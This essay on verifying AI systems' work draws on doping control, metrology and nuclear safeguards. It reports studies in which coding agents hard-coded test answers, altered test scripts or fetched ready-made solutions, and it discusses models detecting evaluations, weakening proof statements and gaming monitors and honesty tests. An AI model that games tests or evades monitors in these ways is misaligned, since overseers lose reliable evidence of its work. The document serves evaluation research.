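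In a doping test, the athlete divides the urine between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in A, the athlete can ask for an analysis of B, and the finding fails if B doesn't confirm it. A custody record shows who handled the bottles and when. Testing B can reveal a mix-up or contamination that happened after A was opened, but not an error in the method if the laboratory uses the same method for both. The equivalent for AI work is to save the exact output with a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) and let a second party score it.

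Custody records give little protection against tampering by the custodian. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials swapped athletes' samples with the laboratory's help. Investigators later found scratches inside bottle caps and samples with salt levels that a human body couldn't have produced.

Laboratories also compare athletes with their own past readings. Suppose, with invented figures, that athletes' average haemoglobin levels have a standard deviation of 8 grams per litre around 148, and that each athlete's readings have a standard deviation of 5 around their own average. A general limit that only 1 per cent of clean readings exceed is

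148 + 2.33 × √(8² + 5²) = 170.

If an athlete's eight earlier readings average 140, combining them with population figures gives a personal limit of about 153. A reading of 160 is then suspicious, although it is well under the general limit. Experts review such cases because altitude and illness also affect the blood, so a suspicious reading doesn't prove doping. The method fails if the athlete was already doping when the laboratory took the earlier readings.

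In the same way, an AI developer can look for sudden changes in a model's scores, speed or style. But AI products change much faster than athletes' bodies do. A new version may really be better, in which case its predecessor's history is a poor reference.

Anti-doping authorities can keep samples for up to ten years and test them again with better instruments. In 2003 a coach anonymously sent US officials a syringe containing THG, a steroid that laboratories didn't know to look for. Chemists developed a test for it, applied it to urine they already had, and caught athletes who had passed earlier tests. The International Olympic Committee later retested samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games, using methods that could detect some steroids much longer after use, and found more than a hundred new cases.

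The developer should keep AI outputs, because storage is cheap and later judges may find faults that current ones miss. It should also keep the logs and the exact version of the model, because a finished report may not show how the model produced it. Later testing can correct the record and expose a pattern, but it can't prevent harm already done by code that has been running for a year.

### Petrol pumps and shop scales

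Legal metrology also has to allow for dishonesty, since the owner of a petrol pump gains if it reads slightly high. OIML publishes model regulations for such instruments, and its member countries commit to adopting them as far as they can.

Control begins with *type approval*. A laboratory tests a few specimens of a new design in heat, cold and damp, and with an unsteady power supply. It also checks whether the owner could alter the calibration without leaving a trace. Officials or authorised firms then check each new instrument before use and seal the parts that adjust it. They recheck it at intervals because instruments wear. OIML's rules typically allow shop scales twice as large an error in service as at the first check.

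Modern pumps and scales are partly software, and a wire seal doesn't protect a program. So the instrument has to show a version number or checksum, which the inspector compares with the approved one. The instrument also records every change to the calibration in a log or counter that the owner can't reset. If makers keep the software that measures and charges separate from the software that shows advertisements, they can update the advertising software without a new approval. The inspector still tests the pump by filling a measuring can of known volume, because a matching checksum doesn't show that the flow meter works.

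The AI counterpart of type approval is to evaluate a particular version of a model, record checksums of its weights, its standing instructions and the grader, and evaluate again when any of them changes. Tasks with known answers, mixed into ordinary work, would serve as the measuring can. They work only if the model can't distinguish them from real tasks. Volkswagen's cars passed their official emissions test because their software detected that they were being tested.

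Approving a type also makes sense only if inspectors can predict from the approved specimens how the others will behave. A petrol pump does one thing under a limited range of conditions, but a model's failure rate can rise when the mix of tasks changes. Inspectors can therefore use a checksum to confirm that a model is the approved one, but they can't predict its behaviour from that match.

### Test data that developers can't see

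In July 2026 NIST launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation to test models on data that their developers can't see. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), organisations with private data submit a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models in an isolated environment. Keeping the data there reduces the risk of the questions getting into training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of their uncertainty.

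The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and aims to offer hundreds of tests eventually. The first tests involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

Participation is voluntary and developers choose which models to submit, so the programme is closer to a calibration service than to a nuclear inspection. Hidden questions also become less secure with use, because every published score reveals a little about them. If a developer submitted 20 versions of a model to a 200-question test, each with a true accuracy of 50 per cent and independent errors, the best score would average about 6.6 percentage points above the true figure. An organiser can limit these problems by restricting submissions and replacing questions.

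A model can suspect that it is being evaluated, and behave differently as a result, even when the test questions have been kept secret.

### Detectors that fail in different ways

The body produces its own testosterone, so finding some in an athlete's urine isn't evidence of doping. Laboratories measure its ratio to a related hormone, epitestosterone, and compare that ratio with the athlete's earlier results. If the ratio looks unusual, they measure the carbon isotopes in the testosterone. Manufacturers usually make the drug from plants whose carbon isotope ratio differs slightly from that of human hormones. The first test depends on the body's hormone balance and the second depends on the source of the carbon, so a single cause is unlikely to make both tests wrong. US regulators also combined tests based on different principles after the heparin contamination.

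Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of cheating. The share that both miss is 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but 5.5 per cent if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. Using two detectors also increases false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest work, independently of the other, acting on an alarm from either brings the false alarm rate to nearly 10 per cent.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching coding agents that cheat. The agents received 154 hard programming problems, each in a folder with visible tests and a script to run them, and could read and edit both. The researchers held back 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten, used AI judges to read the problem and the finished program, and recorded changes to the test files. People reviewed the suspicious cases.

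Cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded answers to particular test cases on 2.1 per cent of them, and Codex, using GPT-5, did so on 0.7 per cent. On the other nine problems, whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, the rates were 33 and 44 per cent respectively. One of these problems had a vast number of valid answers, but its test accepted only one. An evaluator can therefore prevent some cheating by correcting the tests or instructions.

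Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Seven were cheats, three used a shortcut that solved only some cases, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three other shortcut programs passed the hidden tests, which were a random share of the original tests and so had the same gaps as the visible ones. SpecBench's hidden tests, which combined features, could reveal more.

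The AI judges did better. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no confirmed cheating, while GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors. On the nine problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cases of cheating. The judges hadn't seen the tests, so a program written to match a wrong test could look like an honest mistake. The comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, which is little basis for ranking the better judges.

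The check for changed files raised six alarms, all for Google's Gemini. In five cases the agent had passed the tests and then deleted the files, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth it had altered the script before its last run, though its program was correct. The check found no bad programs, but it recorded behaviour not visible in the finished code.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added little once they had a good judge, though the tests are cheaper and harder to manipulate through text in the program. The reviewers examined mostly programs that some detector had flagged, so the count could leave out cheating that got past all the detectors. The conclusion also may not hold for larger projects, because contest programs are short and easy to read, and other researchers have had less success with judges on larger codebases.

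Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Gabor and colleagues cite a METR study in which GPT-5 cheated in 18 of 789 runs. METR's detector missed 16.7 per cent of the cheating and had a false-positive rate of 4.6 per cent. At those rates it would raise about 50 alarms, of which only 15 would be real. Like a large MUF, such an alarm is a reason to investigate further but does not prove wrongdoing.

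### Opponents who know more than the inspector

Plutonium emits radiation and heat, it doesn't vanish, and a bomb needs several kilograms of it. Nuclear inspectors can therefore work out in advance the routes it could take out of a plant and decide where to measure. Evaluators have no comparable way to work out how much honest work a research report should contain, or to list all the ways it could be wrong.

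The inspectors also face opponents who are no more capable than they are. A government may employ excellent physicists, but so can the IAEA. In the THG case, an opponent got ahead on a single point. The laboratories tested for the steroids they knew about and missed THG until somebody sent them the drug. A more capable AI system could be ahead on many points at once, and there might be no informant.

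Inspection depends on cooperation, even at nuclear plants. Lyman quotes the developers of the safeguards at Rokkasho, who considered "open and full cooperation" between the IAEA, the state and the operator the most important factor in the safeguards' success. An AI evaluator similarly needs the developer to provide the right model, complete logs and enough time.

In some ways, AI evaluators have an easier job than nuclear inspectors. They can copy a model, restart it from the same point and change one detail of its situation to see what it does. Inspectors can't rerun last year at Rokkasho to see what would have happened if they had visited on a different day. Evaluators can also examine a model's internal computation, though they understand only part of what they find.

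Deterrence is harder to transfer to AI. The IAEA counts on the risk of early detection to discourage governments, and athletes face bans that can end their careers. It is unclear whether the prospect of detection would make an AI system more honest or only more careful to avoid being caught. But companies do respond to fines and lost contracts, so penalties for bad work give them a reason to look for cheating before the inspector does.

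## Verifying the work of capable AI systems

A checker can be less capable than the system whose work it checks. A program that checks formal proofs can't discover much mathematics, yet even a very capable AI system will almost never get it to accept a false proof. Professionals who compare two finished reports are easier to mislead, and nobody has a dependable way to check a large software project that an AI system built over several days.

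### Proofs that a computer can check

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq provide a formal language for stating a theorem and writing out every step of its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is one of the best uses for language models. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, he argues, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

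In late 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, a team of Claude agents working largely on its own wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, including 29,500 intermediate theorems. Checking the original human proof was slower. Andrew Wiles presented it in June 1993, a reviewer's question exposed a gap about two months later, and Wiles needed a year to find a way around it.

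To trust Claude's result, someone must check what its 13 million lines prove and what they assume, but nobody has to read them all. A program compared Claude's statement of the theorem with the one in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, and confirmed that they match. Lean lets users declare extra axioms, so someone dishonest could declare the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line, but Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

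Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated with only whole numbers, addition and powers, so it is hard to misstate. Claims about software are harder to state correctly. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several programs share. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, they have to decide whether "correct" means that items leave in the order they arrived or that memory never gets corrupted, and whether the computer can run out of memory. However reliable the proof checker's kernel is, it can't reduce this definitional uncertainty.

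### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells formal verification, show how an error in translating a claim into formal language can go unnoticed. Researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false claim, that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5, or 45). The translator wrote it in Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural power of 3 equals 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

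Such errors are common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of them as well formed, but only 60.5 per cent of the total meant the same as the originals, so nearly a third of the accepted statements had a different meaning.

The description of a program can be wrong too. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the database Etcd implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement, it essentially reproduced the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper. The result passed every formal check but described little of how Etcd works. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but about 46 per cent on agreement with the actual code.

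An AI agent rewarded for finished proofs may learn to weaken the statement until it is easy to prove. Tolmach and Klaus recommend that people review the statement, and that a mechanical translator, not a language model, produce the formal version of the program. If a mechanical translator makes a mistake, engineers can fix every translation affected by correcting one rule. They can also run the formal version and the real program on the same inputs and look for differences, though this doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

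### What a no-crash proof covers

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. Anthropic and its partner Theorem turned the expected outcome of each test into a formal statement about the compiled program. Claude then proved that the outcome holds for every input up to a size limit, and Rocq's kernel checked the proof.

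OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report on a Russian software news site, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. During the work, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The 64-megabyte size limit allows more than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different inputs. Running the program on three million random inputs without a crash would support the claim that fewer than one in a million causes a crash. But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, and a proof also covers the inputs an attacker would choose.

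EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the conditions under which the guarantee holds:

| Covered | Left out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library | Other ways of calling the same libraries |
| Inputs under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| A single-threaded program compiled for RISC-V chips | Programs with several threads, or compiled for other chips |
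| A model of Linux with a fixed memory budget | A real computer that departs from the model |
| Normal exit with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results that cause none of these |

Most laptops and phones don't use RISC-V chips, so the compiled program on a typical computer isn't the one that Claude proved safe. Where Claude first had to repair a library, the proof also doesn't cover the unrepaired version that many people still run.

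Wrong results are the largest omission. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a login library that accepts every password would exit normally each time and satisfy a no-crash theorem. Ruling out such a bug takes a stronger theorem. OpenNET reports that Claude proved one of this kind, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib compression conforms to the published standard for its data format.

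Keles (2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*) is optimistic about formal verification but points out that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Even specialists can misjudge what a proof covers. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a computer ran a program correctly. The review describes limits that the system's makers knew about and gaps that were discovered only later. A buyer should therefore ask to see the theorem and its assumptions, much as the buyer of a measuring instrument asks for its range and operating conditions.

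### Blind comparison with professionals

Most office work can't be checked by mathematical proof. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval, introduced in 2025, instead compares AI work with the work of professionals. It covers 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing administration, engineering and finance, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied solutions, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A typical task takes a person about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the unlabeled human and AI versions and pick the better one or call a tie.

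Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83 per cent for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.4.

When ties count as successes, an AI whose work is exactly as good as the professionals' scores above 50 per cent, so 50 per cent is too low a mark for parity. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties and the rest split evenly, the AI wins 40 per cent and ties 20, for a score of 60. This hardly matters at 83 per cent, because the AI lost only 17 per cent of comparisons and the two sides could be level only if about two thirds had been ties.

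A score that high is good evidence that professionals prefer the AI's version of a well-described, self-contained task, but weaker evidence that the AI could do the job. The tasks come with instructions and files, whereas much professional work consists of finding out what the client needs and changing course when the first idea fails. The published results also rest on only 220 tasks, or five per occupation. That is enough for an overall average but far too few to show that the AI matches professionals in a single occupation, such as pharmacists.

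A preference also doesn't show how bad the losing entries are. OpenAI's graders classed about 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, meaning they could cause real harm. Suppose a buyer gains £100 whenever the AI's version is better and loses £100 whenever it is worse. If the AI's version is better in 80 of 100 tasks, the buyer gains £6,000 overall. One extra mistake costing £50,000 in those tasks would lose the buyer more than eight times that amount.

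The reviewers serve as measuring instruments, and they make errors too. Two reviewers agreed about 71 per cent of the time. Each comparison took a little under two hours, far less than the task itself, so reviewers can miss a false figure that would take a day to trace. If developers train a model to win such comparisons, its remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice.

### What each checker missed

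Long software tasks usually have neither a complete formal specification nor a human-written version to compare with the AI's. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes four kinds of checker that Alibaba's researchers used to train coding agents.

Many training tasks were built from real changes to projects on GitHub. Each test suite had to fail on the code before the change and pass on the code after it, but this didn't ensure that the tests matched the instructions. Some tests checked functions unrelated to the task, and some passed only if the agent's code reproduced a typing error from the original. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions that the agent couldn't read. Such faults were much more common among tasks that the agents never solved, so low scores partly reflected bad tasks.

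Test suites also examine only the finished code. In 4.3 per cent of training runs, the agent retrieved a ready-made solution, and 72 per cent of those runs passed, compared with 60 per cent of all runs. The researchers then added a monitor that reads the log of each run and penalises such shortcuts during training. They compared models trained with and without it on three benchmarks, and the averages were:

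| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut detected | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut detected | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who saw only the total would have picked the model that cheated. But the same kind of monitor was used in training and in judging which passes were clean, so a pass that uses a shortcut it can't detect counts as clean. The team tries to catch these shortcuts by having an AI reviewer search recent runs for new tricks, which they add to the monitor's list.

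For web pages, the researchers used an AI judge that assessed the code and screenshots against a checklist of about 26 items per task. Its ranking of eight models was close to people's, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with them on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual comparisons. It is therefore much better for comparing models than for deciding whether to accept a particular page. It couldn't check what happened after a click, and models trained with judges of this type learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this problem and led to better training results.

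The team regards users as the most faithful checkers because they know what they wanted. An AI judge labelled engineers' reactions in about 536,000 exchanges with a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20 per cent of reactions were negative, 3.5 per cent positive and the rest neutral. An engineer who moves on to the next request may be satisfied or may not have found the fault yet. Training that used the labels still raised the model's score on an internal benchmark from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent.

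For whole projects built from a written specification, an AI evaluator inspected the code and wrote its own tests. Early versions often read the code without running it, or tested functions separately and gave good marks to projects that didn't work as a whole, the same gap that SpecBench exposed. The evaluator sometimes repaired the code before marking it, and sometimes explained away failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four versions of a project in 67 per cent of cases, up from 58, but adding still more rules lowered this to 60. The average loss from wrong picks stayed between 8 and 10 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers calculated these figures by treating each project's original test suite as correct, although they had found faults in other test suites.

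*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their checkers. Its experiments support this for the checkers tested, though only with one company's models. Proof checkers are an exception, because nobody has had to make Lean's kernel more sophisticated as Claude has become more capable. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) adds a reason to update a checker even when the model stays the same. A checker that relies on stored copies of web pages can approve an answer that has become wrong since the pages were saved.

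### Chains of calibration

A workshop gauge is calibrated through a documented chain of comparisons that starts from a national standard. A result is *traceable* if an unbroken chain of this kind connects it to a reference, with a stated uncertainty for every step.

Uncertainty grows down the chain, but not by much if each standard is clearly better than the instrument below it. If four successive steps add standard uncertainties of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.04 ohms, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.041 ohms, and nearly all of it comes from the last step. If the step that adds 0.04 ohms were at the top instead, every instrument below it would have an uncertainty of at least 0.04 ohms, however good the instrument was.

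Most AI testing uses human judgment as the reference standard. When experts disagree about which of two reports is better, an AI judge calibrated on their verdicts can reproduce their average opinion more consistently than any single expert can. But nobody can use those verdicts to show that the judge is more accurate than that average.

AI systems can check one another in a chain, which might run from people through a trusted model to a more capable one. If each new judge learns from the previous one's verdicts and reverses 5 per cent of them at random, every link looks sound because neighbouring judges agree 95 per cent of the time. But a yes-or-no verdict matches the original human standard only 86 per cent of the time after three links, and 67 per cent after ten. Comparing every judge directly with people would stop these errors from accumulating, as it did with the copied rods, but people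 can supply verdicts only on tasks they can assess.

Metrologists sometimes extend a scale beyond the range of their best standard. A laboratory can use ten one-kilogram weights, each uncertain by 1 milligram, to calibrate a ten-kilogram weight to about 3.2 milligrams if the errors are independent. This works because masses add. The equivalent for AI work is to split a task into parts that a person can check, but this fails when individually sound parts don't work together.

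Astronomers extend their distance scale by calibrating each method against another where their ranges overlap. They measure the distances of nearby stars by geometry and use them to calibrate Cepheids, stars whose pulsations reveal their true brightness. They then use Cepheids to calibrate exploding stars that are visible much further away. Similarly, an evaluator could calibrate an AI judge on problems that people can still solve and then use it on harder ones. The astronomers' method assumes that distant Cepheids work like near ones. An AI system might behave differently on tasks that people can't check, particularly if it can identify them, and the evaluator couldn't detect this from the tasks used for calibration.

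### Judges no better than the model

To estimate a model's average accuracy, an evaluator can have an AI judge score a very large number of answers, have people label a small random sample of them, and use the labels to correct the judge's average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no such correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

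The limit depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge has scored an unlimited number of answers, *n* labels are as informative as

*n*/(1 − *ρ*²)

labels would be without a judge.

A judge that marks yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own gives a wrong verdict exactly when its own answer is wrong. If the judge and the model it marks each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, the judge gives 100 wrong verdicts. In the best case, all 100 are on answers the model got right. The judge then rejects 200 answers, 100 wrong and 100 right, so *ρ*² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8. As the model and the judge become more accurate, the best-case value of a label approaches 2.

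The judge becomes much more useful once it is clearly better than the model. If its mistakes are half good answers rejected and half bad ones accepted, the same formula gives:

| Judge's correct verdicts | Value of each human label |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 2.1 |
| 99% | 9.3 |

In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings than the theorem allows. The result applies to estimating an average, so a weak judge may still help point out particular mistakes. But the evaluator still needs people who know the right answers, and they are hardest to find for the most capable models.

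The usual reply is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Someone who cannot factor a 300-digit number can still multiply two proposed factors and compare the result with the original number. Such a judge would answer almost no questions correctly itself, but nearly all its verdicts would be right, so it does not meet the theorem's condition. Christiano's plan to let the judge examine the producer's computation is also meant to make the judge's verdicts better than its own answers would suggest.

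*The Verification Horizon* takes the opposite view for coding agents, arguing that producing a complex program has become easier than checking it. The disagreement is partly about what the judge has to establish. A single input that crashes a program shows that the program has a fault, and a weak judge can confirm the crash by running the program on that input. Showing that no input causes a fault is much harder, and a weak judge may not think of the right test.

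The Qwen team also cites Rice's theorem, according to which no method can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But a checker doesn't have to handle every program. It can require the producer to supply a proof and reject any program without one, as Rocq's kernel in effect did for the 239 entry points. A more capable producer helps the checker, because it can supply proofs for more programs. For an essay or a business plan, where nobody knows how to write such a proof, the Qwen team's pessimism seems better founded.

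### Metrology or psychometrics

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, lists metrology among the research priorities for AI safety. It calls for precise and repeatable risk measurements, in the hope that quantitative methods will reduce uncertainty and the need for large safety margins. Guard bands follow the same reasoning, since a better instrument allows a narrower band.

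Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, treat a medical AI system as an instrument that "measures" the patient's state. They match the qualities it needs with those of a measuring instrument and insist that the analogy is more than superficial. Some of the matches are useful. For example, a hospital can state the range of patients for whom a system is suitable, and can test repeatability by submitting the same record several times.

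Zabolotnii and colleagues' analogue of traceability is less convincing. They mean that a doctor can find out which data and mechanisms led to a recommendation, not that a chain of calibrations connects it to a reference. A recommendation can have a perfect audit trail even if nobody has checked the system's recommendations against correct ones. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the analogy, however. They would let a system start by raising alerts, allow it to make recommendations once it had proved reliable, and only then consider letting it act directly within narrow limits.

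In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) argues that the right way to measure an AI system depends on which part of it one measures. Metrology suits physical signals from the hardware. A model's tendency to scheme or collude may be more like what psychologists measure, since researchers have to infer it from many indirect signs. Laying rods end to end adds their lengths, but we have no similar operation for combining a model's reasoning with its honesty, or even for ranking models on either one. AI systems also change with further training, and their behaviour depends heavily on context. Perrier wants a theory that draws on both metrology and psychological measurement.

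Psychometricians have experience comparing scores from different versions of a test, a problem that also affects AI benchmarks. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined seven AI systems that METR had scored on two versions of its time-horizon measure, the length of task that a system completes half the time. A doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, so anyone who joined the two records without converting them would misjudge the rate of progress. With only seven systems, the factor could plausibly be anything from 2.0 to 2.6. Costa estimates that detecting a difference half as large would take about 31 systems scored on both versions.

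Costa also treats human raters as instruments, because some are stricter than others and some avoid extreme marks. Statistical models from psychometrics can separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US agency NIST, introduces draft guidance from January 2026 that describes benchmarks as "a common measurement instrument", but one that can't meet every evaluation objective.

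Psychometrics also provides ways to test whether a score means what its name suggests. If two quite different tests of honesty rank AI systems alike, and neither ranking just follows general ability, the researcher has some reason to think that both measure honesty. But the method works only if systems don't deliberately adjust their answers to suit the tests. Psychologists have the same problem when job applicants fill in personality questionnaires, because a dishonest applicant can easily guess which answers look honest.
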